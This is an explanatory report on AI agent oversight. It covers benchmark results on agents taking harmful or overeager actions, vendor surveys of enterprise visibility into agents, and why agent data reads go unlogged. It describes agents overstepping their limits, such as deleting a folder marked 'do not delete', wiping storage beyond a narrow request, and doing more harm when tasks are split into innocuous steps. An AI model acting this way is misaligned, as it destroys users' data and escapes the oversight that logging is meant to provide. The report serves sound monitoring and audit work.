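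The desktop agents did worst, with rates above 90% for all the open-source models, 73% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 48% for Claude 4.5 Opus. A task counts as harmful if any of its three runs does harm, so these rates are higher than they would be for a single run. Ding and colleagues found 89 tasks on which Opus did harm in all three runs. If it did harm once or twice on each of the other 55 tasks in its total, its rate per run was still between 36% and 42%.

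Many of these tasks involve phishing, gambling sites or harassment, which have little to do with destructive actions. The closest category is system sabotage, which has only 14 tasks. Sonnet did harm on six of them and Opus on three.

### Whether wording or permissions changed the rate

The best-known result from the first benchmark is that agents were overeager more often when the prompt didn't state what the user had authorised. Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 scenarios, one with this statement and one without it, and ran both in Claude Code. Without the statement, the overeager rate rose from 0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8% with two other models.

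The effect was much weaker in the full set of 500 scenarios, which varied several other things at once. The rate with GLM-4.6 was 11.8% when the scenario stated what was off limits and 14.4% when it gave no guidance, a difference that could easily be chance. The results from the small set were also unstable. When the team repeated part of it with a different random seed, the 21.1% rate fell to 6.6%. Stating the limits of a task takes little effort and probably helps, but it is unlikely to bring the rate to zero.

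In SNARE, 26 scenarios triggered a flag in at least 80% of the combinations that ran them. The user had explicitly denied permission in seven of these scenarios and explicitly given it in six. Agents may have ignored the prohibitions in the seven, but the flags in the six with permission suggest that some scenarios trigger SNARE's rules almost regardless of what the user allows.

None of the three experiments tested whether stricter permissions reduce the rate. In the first benchmark, the team switched off confirmation prompts in every harness to measure what agents do when nothing stops them. It still attributes OpenHands' low rate to a policy of asking before continuing. SNARE's results cast doubt on that explanation, as does one of the first benchmark's own examples, in which OpenHands deleted, without asking, a folder containing a file marked "do not delete".

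Ding and colleagues tested a safety instruction that told the agent to identify and refuse harmful actions. On 50 tasks that Opus had failed in all three runs, the instruction cut its failure rate from 100% to 50%. Sonnet's rate fell from 98% to 84%, and one open-source model did not improve. The drop for Opus probably overstates the instruction's effect, because the team chose tasks that Opus had failed every time, and some improvement was likely on a second try even without the instruction.

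Dividing the work among several agents had a larger effect. In one set-up, a coordinating agent running GPT-5 split the task into steps and passed them to Sonnet, which operated the desktop. Sonnet did harm on 73% of the tasks when working alone and on 92.7% when working with the coordinator. To find out why, Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone and gave it the list of steps instead of the user's request. The share of these tasks on which it did harm rose from 27.9% to 79.1%. A step such as typing a username looks harmless to an agent that doesn't know its purpose.

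Having the coordinator hand out larger steps helped a little. It refused 5 of 80 test tasks when each step could contain only two actions, and 15 when it had to describe the whole task at once. Almost all refusals came at the start of a task, and agents rarely stopped later, even if the danger only became visible then.

### How far the results carry over to companies

Like the case reports, *Agents of Chaos* shows that certain failures can happen in the laboratory, but not how often. Benchmarks record the total number of runs, which incident collections lack, so researchers can calculate failure rates and compare models, harnesses and prompts under the same conditions. But each percentage depends on which tasks the researchers chose and what they counted as harm, as the reversal for OpenHands shows.

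A benchmark rate is also not the share of a company's tasks that will go wrong, since most ordinary tasks contain no trap. A company would need to estimate:

harmful tasks = all tasks × share that offer a chance to overreach × share of those in which the agent takes it

If 1% of tasks offered such a chance and the agent took it in 10% of those, one task in 1,000 would go wrong. Uber runs more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, so if each session were one task, about ten would go wrong daily. The 10% is close to the average in the first benchmark, but the 1% is invented, and none of these experiments measures how often such chances arise.

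The rate could be higher or lower in real conditions. Approval gates and sandboxes, which the first benchmark did not use, should lower it. Longer tasks should raise it because they give an agent more chances to go wrong. The coding benchmarks stopped each run after five or ten minutes, and most of the desktop agents had 15 or 20 steps. A script that runs forever does little damage in ten minutes, so Ash's background scripts might have looked harmless in these tests. The benchmarks also measure almost nothing about request flooding, since they mainly track files, commands and screens rather than the load on other services.

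The models tested also limit these results, because newer ones may do better, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Wang and colleagues' reconstructions of past incidents. A company would get the most useful figure by running scenarios like these on a copy of its own systems, with its own harness, permissions and instructions. It could then measure how often the agent goes too far and test whether its monitoring detects this, which none of the three benchmarks did.

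## Surveys of what companies say they can see

A test of one company's monitoring reveals little about other companies, so vendors and industry groups have surveyed companies about what they can see. About a dozen of these surveys have appeared since May 2025, and their headline figures look contradictory. In one, 90% of executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools, while in another, 92% of organisations said they lacked full visibility into their AI identities, the accounts and keys that AI systems use. Companies that sell security software paid for most of the surveys, and the results are what people said about their employers, not measurements of the employers' systems.

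### Who asked whom

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association for the security industry, ran four of the surveys, each for a different vendor. For Token Security, it asked whether companies had discovered agents they had not known about (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). For Zenity, it asked how often agents exceeded their permissions (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). For Aembit, it asked about telling agents and people apart (Baron, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, 2026). These three vendors paid for the surveys and helped write the questionnaires. The fourth survey, for Strata Identity, covered registers of agents.

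Several other sponsors sell software that manages logins and permissions. *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems* (Çıtak, 2026) describes a survey by one of them, Saviynt, with the research group Cybersecurity Insiders. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) compares executives with office workers. SailPoint's survey (2025) predates most of the incidents in the public collections. NeuralTrust, which sells agent security, surveyed security leaders at large firms for *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026). *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the survey with the largest sample, by the technology company Thales.

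Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, has two survey samples that are easy to confuse. Much of the coverage cites 919 respondents, but Gravitee (2026) attributes its main figures to 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. Shadow AI Watch explains that the 750 come from a separate survey that the research firm Opinion Matters ran in December 2025.

| Sponsor | Date | Respondents | Main results | Margin of error if the sample were random |
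|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | 68% claim high visibility, 82% found an unknown agent, 65% had an incident | ±4.8 points |
| Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | 53% say agents exceed their permissions, 47% had an incident | ±4.6 |
| Aembit | January 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals | 68% cannot "very clearly" tell agents' actions from people's | ±6.5 |
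| Saviynt | Published January 2026 | 235 senior security leaders | 92% lack full visibility, 33% had an incident or near miss | ±6.4 |
| Gravitee | Published February 2026 | 750 technology executives, and 919 people in a separate sample | 88% experienced or suspected an incident | ±3.6 for 750, ±3.2 for 919 |
| Okta | March 2026 | 292 executives and 492 workers | 90% of executives are confident in their visibility, 52% of workers have used unapproved tools | ±5.7 and ±4.4 |
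| Thales | Published February 2026 | 3,120 security and IT professionals | 34% know where all their data is | ±1.8 |
| SailPoint | Published May 2025 | 353 IT professionals | 52% can track and audit all data that agents use or share | ±5.2 |
| NeuralTrust | August and September 2025 | 164 security and data leaders | 19.5% had an incident | ±7.7 |

### How far the percentages could be off

The last column gives the usual 95% margin for a random sample of *n* people when a share *p* of them gives a certain answer:

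margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin of error is widest when *p* is one half. For Token Security's 418 respondents, that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/418) = 0.048, or about 5 percentage points either way.

But these samples are not random, because people chose whether to answer an online questionnaire about AI agents. Those who had just dealt with an incident may have been more likely to answer. If companies with an incident were twice as likely to take part, a true rate of 48% would appear as 65%, because (2 × 48)/(2 × 48 + 52) = 0.65. That 17-point error is more than three times the sampling margin, and a larger sample recruited the same way would not reduce it. Other errors probably lower the reported rate, because some respondents will not know about an incident and others will not want to admit one.

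The headlines also refer to "organizations" or "enterprises", although the respondents are individuals. Someone on a security team may know nothing about the agents the marketing department uses.

### Why incident figures range from 20% to 88%

Gravitee's 88% figure includes every respondent whose firm "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident related to agents in the past twelve months. An unfounded suspicion therefore counts the same as a confirmed incident. Retellings often leave out "suspected". VentureBeat, for example, writes that 88% reported incidents.

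Okta asked executives whether their organisation had "experienced any AI-related security issues or close calls" in the past twelve months, and 58% said yes. These could include an employee pasting a password into a chatbot, even if no agent was involved.

NeuralTrust asked a narrower question: "Has your organization experienced a security incident related to AI agents?" Only 19.5% said yes, but 46% of the sample had not started using agents. If none of those organisations had an incident, the rate among the rest was about 36%, which is closer to the 47% in the survey for Zenity.

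Wording does not explain all the differences between the surveys. Saviynt's respondents reported fewer incidents than Zenity's (33% against 47%), even though Saviynt's figure includes near misses and covers AI systems in general. Token Security's figure was 65%, 18 points higher than Zenity's, although the Alliance ran both surveys within a few months and recruited similar professionals. Even if both samples had been random, chance would account for only about 6.5 points of that gap. Companies may have had more incidents as they adopted more agents, but the sponsor and the questionnaire had also changed.

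The surveys also define agents differently. Okta described agents as autonomous systems that act without human intervention, but its examples included Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot, which many people use only to draft text or complete lines of code. With this description, 92% of executives reported widespread or moderate use of agents. In NeuralTrust's survey about half a year earlier, 14% had agents in production and another 40% were running pilots. ASIS International cites a March 2026 Ponemon Institute survey in which 38% had fully or partly adopted agentic AI. Definitions can differ even within a company. Baron reports that 63% of respondents agreed that their own teams described agents inconsistently.

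A rough comparison with the incident collections suggests that many of the reported incidents were minor. Gravitee based its estimate of 3 million agents on an average of 36.9 agents per firm and official counts of about 85,000 US and UK firms with at least 250 employees. If 88% of those firms had an incident, that would be about 75,000 firms in one year, while the public collections hold a few hundred cases each. Most incidents probably go unpublished, but some of this gap must come from firms counting suspected incidents and small mishaps.

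In the survey for Token Security, by contrast, none of the respondents with an incident said that it had no material impact on the business, and 61% reported exposed data. That could mean the incidents were serious, or that people only call something an incident once it has done damage.

The 53% of respondents who saw agents exceed their permissions is just as hard to interpret as a measure of harm. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that is meant only to suggest suppliers but emails one to ask for a quote. This is overeager, but far less serious than deleting a database. The 53% chose "occasionally" or "sometimes", and 8% said "never". Zenity's chief executive nevertheless called such violations routine for nine in ten organisations, apparently counting everyone who did not say "never".

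### Full, high and very clear visibility

The claims that 68% have high visibility and that 92% lack full visibility are compatible. A company that knows about 45 of its 50 agents could truthfully report high but not full visibility.

Whether a company keeps a register of its agents is a more concrete test of visibility. In its survey for Strata Identity, which Strata dates to September and October 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 21% of organisations kept a real-time register and 32% kept one that was not updated in real time. The rest had none, were planning one or did not know. Some of the 68% who claimed in January to have high visibility were therefore probably relying on general familiarity with their agents and had no register to check, although the two surveys had different respondents.

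Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) also reports a figure of 21%, for companies with a complete and current inventory of agents and their connections. The press release described this as only 21% having "visibility", which would count a company whose list was a week out of date as having none. VentureBeat attributes another 21% figure to Gravitee, for organisations that can see what their agents are doing as they run. The three figures measure different abilities, so they do not confirm one another.

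Gravitee's best-known monitoring figure is a share of agents, not companies. According to its release, 47% of agents are not actively monitored and secured, while other coverage of the survey puts the unmonitored share at 53%. Someone has probably swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares. The share is about half either way, but both figures are based on executives' estimates, which are unlikely to include agents the executives don't know about.

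In Baron's survey, only 32% of respondents said they could "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) drops the "very", although the other 68% include everyone who gave any weaker answer. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that started them, though only 25% agreed strongly.

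Both answers can be right if tracing is possible but slow, as it was at Mara's company. Slow tracing may be common, because 43% of Baron's respondents had agents using shared service accounts and 31% had agents acting under a person's identity (respondents could choose more than one answer).

The results also depend on who answers. In Okta's survey, 95% of executives were confident that their organisation could detect AI acting outside its intended scope. In Saviynt's, 95% of security leaders doubted that they could detect or contain the misuse of agents. In Zenity's, 16% of respondents were highly confident of detecting threats specific to agents. Security leaders deal with detection failures directly, while Okta's sample included chief executives, who may hear about few of them. SailPoint's results, reported in Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise*,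 support this explanation. In that survey, 71% described IT teams as informed about which data agents can access, compared with 34% for executives. Still, 91% of Okta's executives led or oversaw teams responsible for AI, so they were not all remote from the subject.

### What 68% and 82% show together

In the survey for Token Security, 68% of respondents claimed high visibility, and 82% had discovered an unknown agent within the past year. If everyone answered both questions, at least 50% of respondents were in both groups (68 + 82 − 100 = 50). So at least 50 out of every 68 respondents who claimed high visibility, or almost three in four, had discovered an unknown agent.

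These companies may still have been right to be confident. A security team that searches thoroughly will find more unknown agents than one that never looks, and the agents it finds are no longer unknown. The survey answers therefore don't fully support the Alliance's headline that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents. A company could have found a forgotten agent in March, installed a discovery tool in April and had good reason to be confident by January. The 18% that found nothing may have had a complete list, or they may not have searched.

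The 82% figure also doesn't measure how much each company had missed. A company that found one forgotten script alongside 500 known agents counts the same as one that found 200 unknown agents, although 41% of respondents had made such discoveries more than once.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains the two figures by distinguishing operational visibility, which is enough for daily work, from the fuller knowledge needed to be sure that controls cover every agent. This explanation is sensible because people judge their visibility by the agents they know about, so their confidence is poor evidence that they know about all of them. To measure how many of its agents a company knows about, researchers would have to ask for its list first and then search its systems independently. If the list had 40 agents and the search found those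 and ten more, the company knew of at most 80%.

Even a complete list shows only which agents exist. Mara's company could have had her coding agent on its register without knowing that the agent had deleted the photographs.

Okta's comparison of confident executives with workers who use unapproved tools has similar limits. 52% of the workers said they had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval at least once, but only 24% did so regularly. All of the workers had used AI in the previous three months, so the figures do not represent staff in general. Many of the tools were chatbots, and a company may be able to see a tool that it has not approved. The results varied by country, from 31% in France to 67% in the US. If the workers were distributed across countries in the same proportions as the whole sample, the French figure is based on only about 50 people.

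### Whether companies know what agents have read

SailPoint's survey asked most directly about data. Help Net Security reports that 52% of companies said they could track and audit all the data their agents used or shared.

Even the 52% seems high compared with the results of the Thales survey, which covered data in general. Lichtenberg reports that only 34% of organisations knew where all their data was, and only 39% could fully classify it. A company that does not know where its customer records are can log which files an agent opens, but it may not be able to tell which files contain those records. The surveys had different samples and were published nine months apart, so the 18-point difference is not an estimate of how many companies were wrong. But Thales surveyed only firms with at least $100 million in annual revenue, which should have more resources for tracking data than most.

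Of SailPoint's respondents, 80% also said their agents had taken unintended actions of some kind, and 39% said agents had accessed unauthorised systems. Both figures count only what somebody noticed, so a company with better logs could report more such events than one with worse logs, even if its agents behaved better.

### How long detection takes

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 58% of respondents in the survey for Zenity said detection and response take five hours or longer. This combines the time to notice a problem with the time to deal with it. A company that notices a deletion after five minutes and spends six hours restoring the data falls into the same group as one that takes six hours to notice, although only the first had a chance to stop the agent while it was still running.

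It is also unclear whether the respondents were describing real incidents. Only 47% had experienced one in the past year, but 58% gave this answer. Either the 58% counts only those who had an incident, which would make it about 27% of the sample, or some people were guessing how long their company would need.

Five hours would be quick enough to use Railway's 48-hour undo, but far too slow to interrupt a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

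### How much the sponsors matter

Vendors benefit when companies believe they cannot see their agents. Zenity (2026) says the results will help security leaders "make the case internally" for spending on agent security. Token Security (2026) writes that its survey "confirmed what we've suspected". A sponsor that helps write the questionnaire can influence which problems it covers and how broadly it defines them, though neither statement shows that anyone manipulated the data.

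NeuralTrust's report shows that a sponsor can also make results look more dramatic in the summary. In the summary, 72% of enterprises have implemented or are scaling agents, but in the detailed results, 14% have agents in production and 40% have them in pilots. The share that monitors agent activity is 65% in the summary and 42% in the detailed results. This second discrepancy makes companies look better prepared, so carelessness may explain more than salesmanship. Either way, the detailed results are safer to cite.

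The surveys consistently find that many companies lack a complete list of their agents and cannot always tell what those agents did. This consistency is weaker evidence than the number of surveys suggests, because the sponsors have similar interests, the Alliance ran four of the surveys, and all of the surveys rely on people assessing their own employers. It is still more convincing than any single percentage, particularly for concrete questions. A respondent can check whether the company keeps a register, but "high visibility" has no fixed meaning.

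VentureBeat, a news outlet, surveyed 108 enterprises and found that the most common security set-up lets companies monitor agents without enforcing limits on what they do. This supports the vendors' claim that controls lag behind adoption, but it also suggests that many companies have some monitoring. With 108 respondents, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points even if the sample were random.

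## Why an agent's data access often goes unseen

Surveys suggest that many companies don't know what their agents have read. The surveys don't explain why, but the documentation for cloud services and agent products explains much of it. An agent can read a file without leaving any record, or leave a record that doesn't identify the person, the task or the document.

### Nothing breaks when an agent reads

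Reading a file doesn't cause errors the way deleting one does. Any harm usually comes later, when text from the file appears in an answer to someone who should not have it. The person who notices may not know that an agent was involved.

A company also can't undo a read the way it can restore deleted files from a backup, because a colleague or competitor who has seen a price can't be made to forget it. Noticing the problem early can still stop the information from spreading further.

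Harmful reads are also hard to pick out because agents read so much. An agent may open dozens of permitted files to answer one question. Permitted reads can also reveal sensitive information when combined. A list of order volumes and a list of total payments may each be harmless, but together they reveal a supplier's discount. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits how much information an agent may combine for a given task. Only a later audit can find such cases, and it needs a record of the reads.

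### What cloud providers log by default

The three largest cloud providers automatically log administrative changes, such as a new user or a changed permission, but leave out most reads of stored data.

AWS uses the term "data events" for operations on the contents of a data store, such as reading a file in S3 (AWS's file storage) or using a Bedrock knowledge base (a searchable collection of documents for AI applications). According to *Logging data events*, AWS's audit log omits these events unless the customer turns on logging for them, at extra cost.

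Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes a similar split. Google logs configuration changes, and customers cannot turn this off. Its Data Access logs, which cover reads, are off by default because they can be very large, except for BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Agents can also reach Google's services through its Model Context Protocol servers, and customers have to turn on the logs for those too. Even when these logs are on, an investigator with only the basic log-viewing role cannot open Data Access logs in their usual location and could wrongly conclude that there were no reads.

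Microsoft's cloud, Azure, logs administrative activity automatically but does not collect "resource logs" by default, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*. Microsoft lists reads of stored files among these resource logs. Customers need a separate setting for each resource, so they can easily miss one. In Azure SQL Database, selecting the "audit" category in these settings does not start database auditing, which customers must turn on separately.

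These defaults exist largely because of cost. Tenable's *3.13 Ensure Storage logging is Enabled for Blob Service* reproduces an item from an older version of a security checklist for Azure. It recommends logging reads, writes and deletions, but warns customers to check that they need this much logging before paying to store it. AWS's *WKLD.07* recommends data events for storage that holds sensitive data, but customers choose read and write events separately, so a company can log every change to a file without logging any reads.

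These defaults can hide deletions too. On AWS, deleting a single file is also a data event, so the audit log omits it by default. The log at Mara's company showed the deletions because her agent removed whole buckets, which counts as an administrative change. Unlogged deletions are still easier to notice than unlogged reads, because someone who needs a deleted file will eventually find it missing, while a read leaves no trace.

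Documentation describes the default logging settings, but not how many customers keep them. Companies with a security team may well have switched on read logging for their most sensitive data. Companies that wait until after an incident to switch it on will have no record of earlier reads.

A read can be logged and still go unnoticed. Expel, a company that monitors other companies' systems for attacks, uses Google's Data Access logs to investigate alerts from other sources but does not offer detection based on those logs, according to Expel's *Google Cloud Platform*. A harmful read that triggers no alert elsewhere could therefore go unnoticed indefinitely.

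### Whose login the agent used

A read log records only the account that opened the file. If an agent uses an employee's login or a shared service account, the log doesn't show that an agent was involved, just as with deletions. An investigator at Mara's company could match the source address to a laptop, but that may not work when an agent runs in the cloud. Google Cloud's logs give the caller's address only as "private" when one of its services calls another over Google's internal network, or when a service account owned by Google makes the call on behalf of a user.

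### Passages that another program copied earlier

Many company assistants search an index instead of opening the original documents. An indexing program copies the documents in advance, splits them into passages and stores them in a form that makes similar text easy to find. When an employee asks a question, the assistant retrieves the passages that best match it and adds them to the model's prompt.

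The document store can then record only the indexing program's read, which may have happened weeks before. It has no record of the agent's search because the agent never contacted the store. An investigator checking who opened a confidential contract will find the indexing program, which opened every other document too.

A useful record of an agent's data access would have to come from the index or the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this record should identify the retrieved passages, their source documents, how closely they matched the query and which access filter applied. Often nobody keeps such a record. Replying to O'Regan's forum question, *Azure AI Search*, a Microsoft employee explained that this search service stores no query logs unless the customer sets them up. If the application connects with a shared key, the service cannot monitor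 what individual users access. Microsoft tells customers who need this monitoring to build it into their own application.

The citations under an assistant's answer are a poor substitute for a log of the data it accessed. AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer products that link answers to sources, but *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the model generates these citations and that they are not tamper-evident records. A model can also receive a passage without citing it.

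Agents that store notes in long-term memory have the same problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, found 88 works on tracing an action to the stored records behind it, and describes this research as sparse and shallow. If nobody recorded which entry led to an action at the time, an investigator can see what the memory contains now but can't tell which entry was responsible.

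### Files read through the shell

A coding agent on a laptop can read files without contacting any company system. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used agents (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a shell command, edits a file or reads outside the folder where it started. It can therefore read anything inside that folder without asking, including a customer list that someone saved there.

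Shell commands can also read far more than they display. If the agent searches a folder for the word "discount", the command may open 500 files and print matching lines from six. The harness transcript contains the command and those lines, but no list of the other 494 files. The model never received the contents of those files, so the omission matters less than it seems. But if the agent's script reads all 500 files and sends them to another service, the transcript may contain only the script and a short success message.

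Endpoint logs may not help either, because ordinary programs open files so often that recording every read would be difficult. If the files were local copies, the company's cloud storage has at most a record of an employee downloading them, perhaps months earlier.

### When the record is in someone else's log

Agents often reach outside services through connectors, programs that translate an agent's request into a call to, say, a customer database. Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index support connectors that use the Model Context Protocol. A study cited by Surapani and colleagues found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories for this protocol. If an outside company runs the connector, that company may hold the only record of which customers' data the agent fetched. The company using the agent then has to ask the connector's operator, which may have deleted the record or never kept one.

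The company's own log can also look complete when it isn't. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a log that records every call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. They say the action is covered but not recoverable. A company with such a log could record every call its agents made and still not know which records they had read.

### Sub-agents that lose the original request

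When one agent hands part of a task to another, the log may show that data was read but not why. Nian and colleagues argue that current traces rarely record handoffs, retries and approvals as separate stages.

Surapani and colleagues point out that sub-agents may not receive the original request, because the agents in between can shorten or drop it. For example, an employee might ask for last year's chair prices, and the coordinating agent might tell a sub-agent to "get all supplier contracts". In the sub-agent's log, reading every contract would look like what someone had asked for. Only a person who could also see the employee's request could tell that the sub-agent had read too much.

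### Agents that nobody registered

An employee can connect an agent to company data without telling anyone. Nobody then sets up an export of its transcripts, and other systems record its reads as the employee's own.

Web traffic doesn't always reveal such agents. Staufer and colleagues found that 6 of the 30 agents identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses. Seven publish a stable name and a list of network addresses that a website can check. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. A signature could help a company find agents on its own web applications, but it identifies the product, not the employee who started the task.

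### Forty passages and three files

Suppose Tomas, who buys chairs for Mara's furniture shop, asks the company's AI assistant at 10:15 for a summary of what the shop pays its suppliers. The assistant searches an index four times and gets ten passages each time. It then reads three spreadsheets from cloud storage through an API, using a service account called "assistant-prod". At 10:17 Tomas receives a one-page summary with five citations.

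Two weeks later, a supplier complains that a competitor knows the discount in its confidential contract. The company wants to know whether the assistant read that contract for Tomas. An indexing program had copied the contract and 2,600 other documents into the index the night before he asked.

The assistant saves conversations but not search results. The table compares what an investigator would find with default settings and with read logging on.

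| Log | Default settings | With read logging | Question that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved conversation | Tomas's request, the summary and five citations | The same | What else did the model receive? |
| Search index | Nothing | Four queries made with a shared key | Which passages came back, and for whom? |
| Cloud storage | Nothing | Three files read by assistant-prod, and the indexing program's reads the night before | Who asked for the three files? |
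| Administrative log | Nothing, because no settings changed | The same | Did anyone read anything? |
| Identity provider | Tomas's sign-in at 08:50 | The same | What happened after he signed in? |

With default settings, the investigator can identify the three spreadsheets only if the summary cites them. The contract is not among the five citations, but the model received forty passages, and some of them may have come from the contract.

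With read logging, the investigator learns that the contract was not one of the three files, but linking those files to Tomas is still guesswork. If employees send the assistant 120 requests an hour and each takes two minutes, about four are running at any moment (120 × 2 ÷ 60). Going by the time alone, about four people could have caused the read.

The forty passages are even harder to identify. The investigator could rerun the four queries, but the indexing program has updated the index every night since, so the results may differ. A passage from the contract that appears now may not have been in the index two weeks ago, or may have ranked too low for the assistant to receive it.

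The company therefore cannot establish whether the assistant read the contract. Nian and colleagues treat this as a separate audit outcome, in which the record leaves it undecidable whether an agent followed or broke a rule. They show that a single missing field can cause this however many events the log contains. Here the missing field is the list of retrieved passages. The gap is also unfair to Tomas, who may have had nothing to do with the leak but cannot use the logs to prove it.

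### What inspections of agent products found

Staufer and colleagues inspected what 30 agents show their users. Ten showed detailed traces of the agent's actions along with its reasoning. Another six summarized the reasoning but gave no detailed records of tool calls. Thirteen of the 30 are meant for companies and are the most likely to work with company data. For many of these, the public documentation did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

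The Index also reports that 12 agents had no usage monitoring, or only told users when they reached a usage limit. The Index treats usage monitoring separately from traces, so these agents may still have had activity logs. In the entry for Claude Code, usage monitoring refers to how much of the context window the user has filled.

A trace on the user's screen is also different from an audit log. Tomas could watch his assistant list the files it opens, but the list would help an investigator two weeks later only if someone had saved it. So the ten agents with detailed traces may still leave a company without usable records. Some of the other agents may keep good logs that their developers don't describe publicly.

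Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test the agents' behaviour. They asked the developers for corrections, but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. Their information ends on 31 December 2025, so some products will have changed since. The Index is good evidence of how little a customer can learn before buying an agent, but weaker evidence of what the agents log.

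Nian and colleagues reported 617 security findings in six prominent open-source projects. They take this as a sign that agent systems often lack the basic security that reliable records depend on. The total doesn't measure how many data reads these projects fail to record.

### What identity and data-loss tools cover

Security teams may already have identity and data-loss tools, which are useful for agents but solve only part of the problem. Identity tools control who can sign in and what each account may open. Data-loss tools look for sensitive content, such as customer records or card numbers, as it leaves the company by email, upload or copying. The table is based on what such tools usually do, and individual products vary.

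| Cause of the unseen read | Identity tools | Data-loss tools |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's login | Name the employee, but not the agent | Apply the employee's usual rules |
| Shared service account | Can replace it with separate accounts | Little help |
| No read logging by default | Limit access, but do not create the missing log | May catch the data if it leaves later |
| Search index | Can limit results to what the user may see | May miss text that the model has reworded |
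| Shell on a laptop | Little control over local files after sign-in | May catch uploads and copying |
| Outside connector | Can approve or withdraw its access | Miss data that passes between two outside services |
| Sub-agents | Can give each one its own account, but do not preserve the request | Little help |
| Unregistered agent | May find it if it needs new access approved | May catch uploads to unapproved services |

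Data-loss tools would probably have missed Tomas's summary because it stayed inside the company and the model had put the prices into its own sentences. If the company had approved the model's provider, sending the passages to the model would not have triggered an alarm either.

Identity tools would have helped more. Microsoft describes a feature of Azure AI Search that limits each search to documents the user may open. If the shop had used it and Tomas had no access to the contract, the assistant should not have received any of the contract's text. The company could then have ruled him out without knowing which forty passages the search returned, as long as it could show what his permissions were that day.

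This works only if the permissions are narrow and current. The index keeps its own copy of them, which someone has to refresh when access to the original document changes. If Tomas had access to every supplier contract, as a buyer well might, the limit would show only that the assistant could have read this contract.

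## Logs that can reconstruct what an agent did

Tomas's company could not tell whether its assistant had read the leaked contract, because nobody had stored the list of retrieved passages. To reconstruct what an agent did, an investigator needs the right details in each record, links between records, and some assurance that nobody has changed the records.

### What one record needs to hold

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by its operation, target and arguments, the chain of people and programs on whose authority it was made, the scope of the delegation, the time and session, and the evidence of where the instructions came from. An investigator also needs the result and a link to the step that led to the call.

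Suppose Mara's furniture shop had kept such a record when her agent deleted the product photographs:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | Thursday, 16:04:07 |
| User | Mara, signed in through the identity provider |
| Agent | Coding agent on Mara's laptop, with harness and model versions |
| Request | "Clear out the old staging storage", typed at 16:02 |
| Parent step | Start of the deletion script, 16:04:05 |
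| Authority used | deploy-bot key, which can delete any bucket |
| Approval | None, because Mara had allowed scripts in her project folder |
| Tool and operation | Storage service, delete bucket |
| Arguments | Bucket name `staging-media` |
| Data touched | 4,312 product photographs |
| Result | Deleted, with the cloud provider's request number |

The record shows what the agent deleted and when, and that the deletion succeeded. An investigator can use the request number to confirm the deletion in the cloud audit log.

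The record identifies both the agent and the person behind it, so the investigator no longer has to match a network address and a time to a transcript that expires after 30 days. It still lists deploy-bot, but as the authority the agent used, so nobody would mistake the action for the nightly backup. The request also shows that Mara had asked for something narrower.

Mara's harness could not have produced this record alone, because her agent's script sent the deletion requests itself. The company would need a separate component that holds the deploy-bot key and makes the calls for the agent, much like the design in *Agent Authenticator*. That component would also have to look up the bucket's contents before deleting it, since the storage service may not report them after the deletion.

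### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company could store this text too. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a logging system that deliberately leaves out the reasoning and records the action the model proposed. They argue that reasoning text varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the model provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

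The reasoning text may also omit what caused the action. For example, a sentence in a retrieved document can influence a model that never mentions it. The reasoning is still better evidence than the apology Crane got after the deletion at PocketOS, because it is already in the model's context when the model produces the tool call, so it can influence the call. If a company stores the reasoning, investigators should use it for leads and check them against other records.

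The exact input to the model is more useful for finding a cause. An investigator can rerun the step several times each with and without a suspicious passage, and compare how often the model makes the same call. This works only if the company stored the whole input and the provider still offers that version of the model.

### From debugging traces to audit evidence

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for tracking what agents do. They assessed real-time monitoring, activity logs and agent identifiers, which show whether an agent is involved in an interaction and which one. The identifiers were meant to cover everything an agent does, including its use of outside services, whereas a watermark covers only the text, images or sound it produces. Because more informative records are also more intrusive, they described versions of each measure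 that collected more or less data. They did not build a working system.

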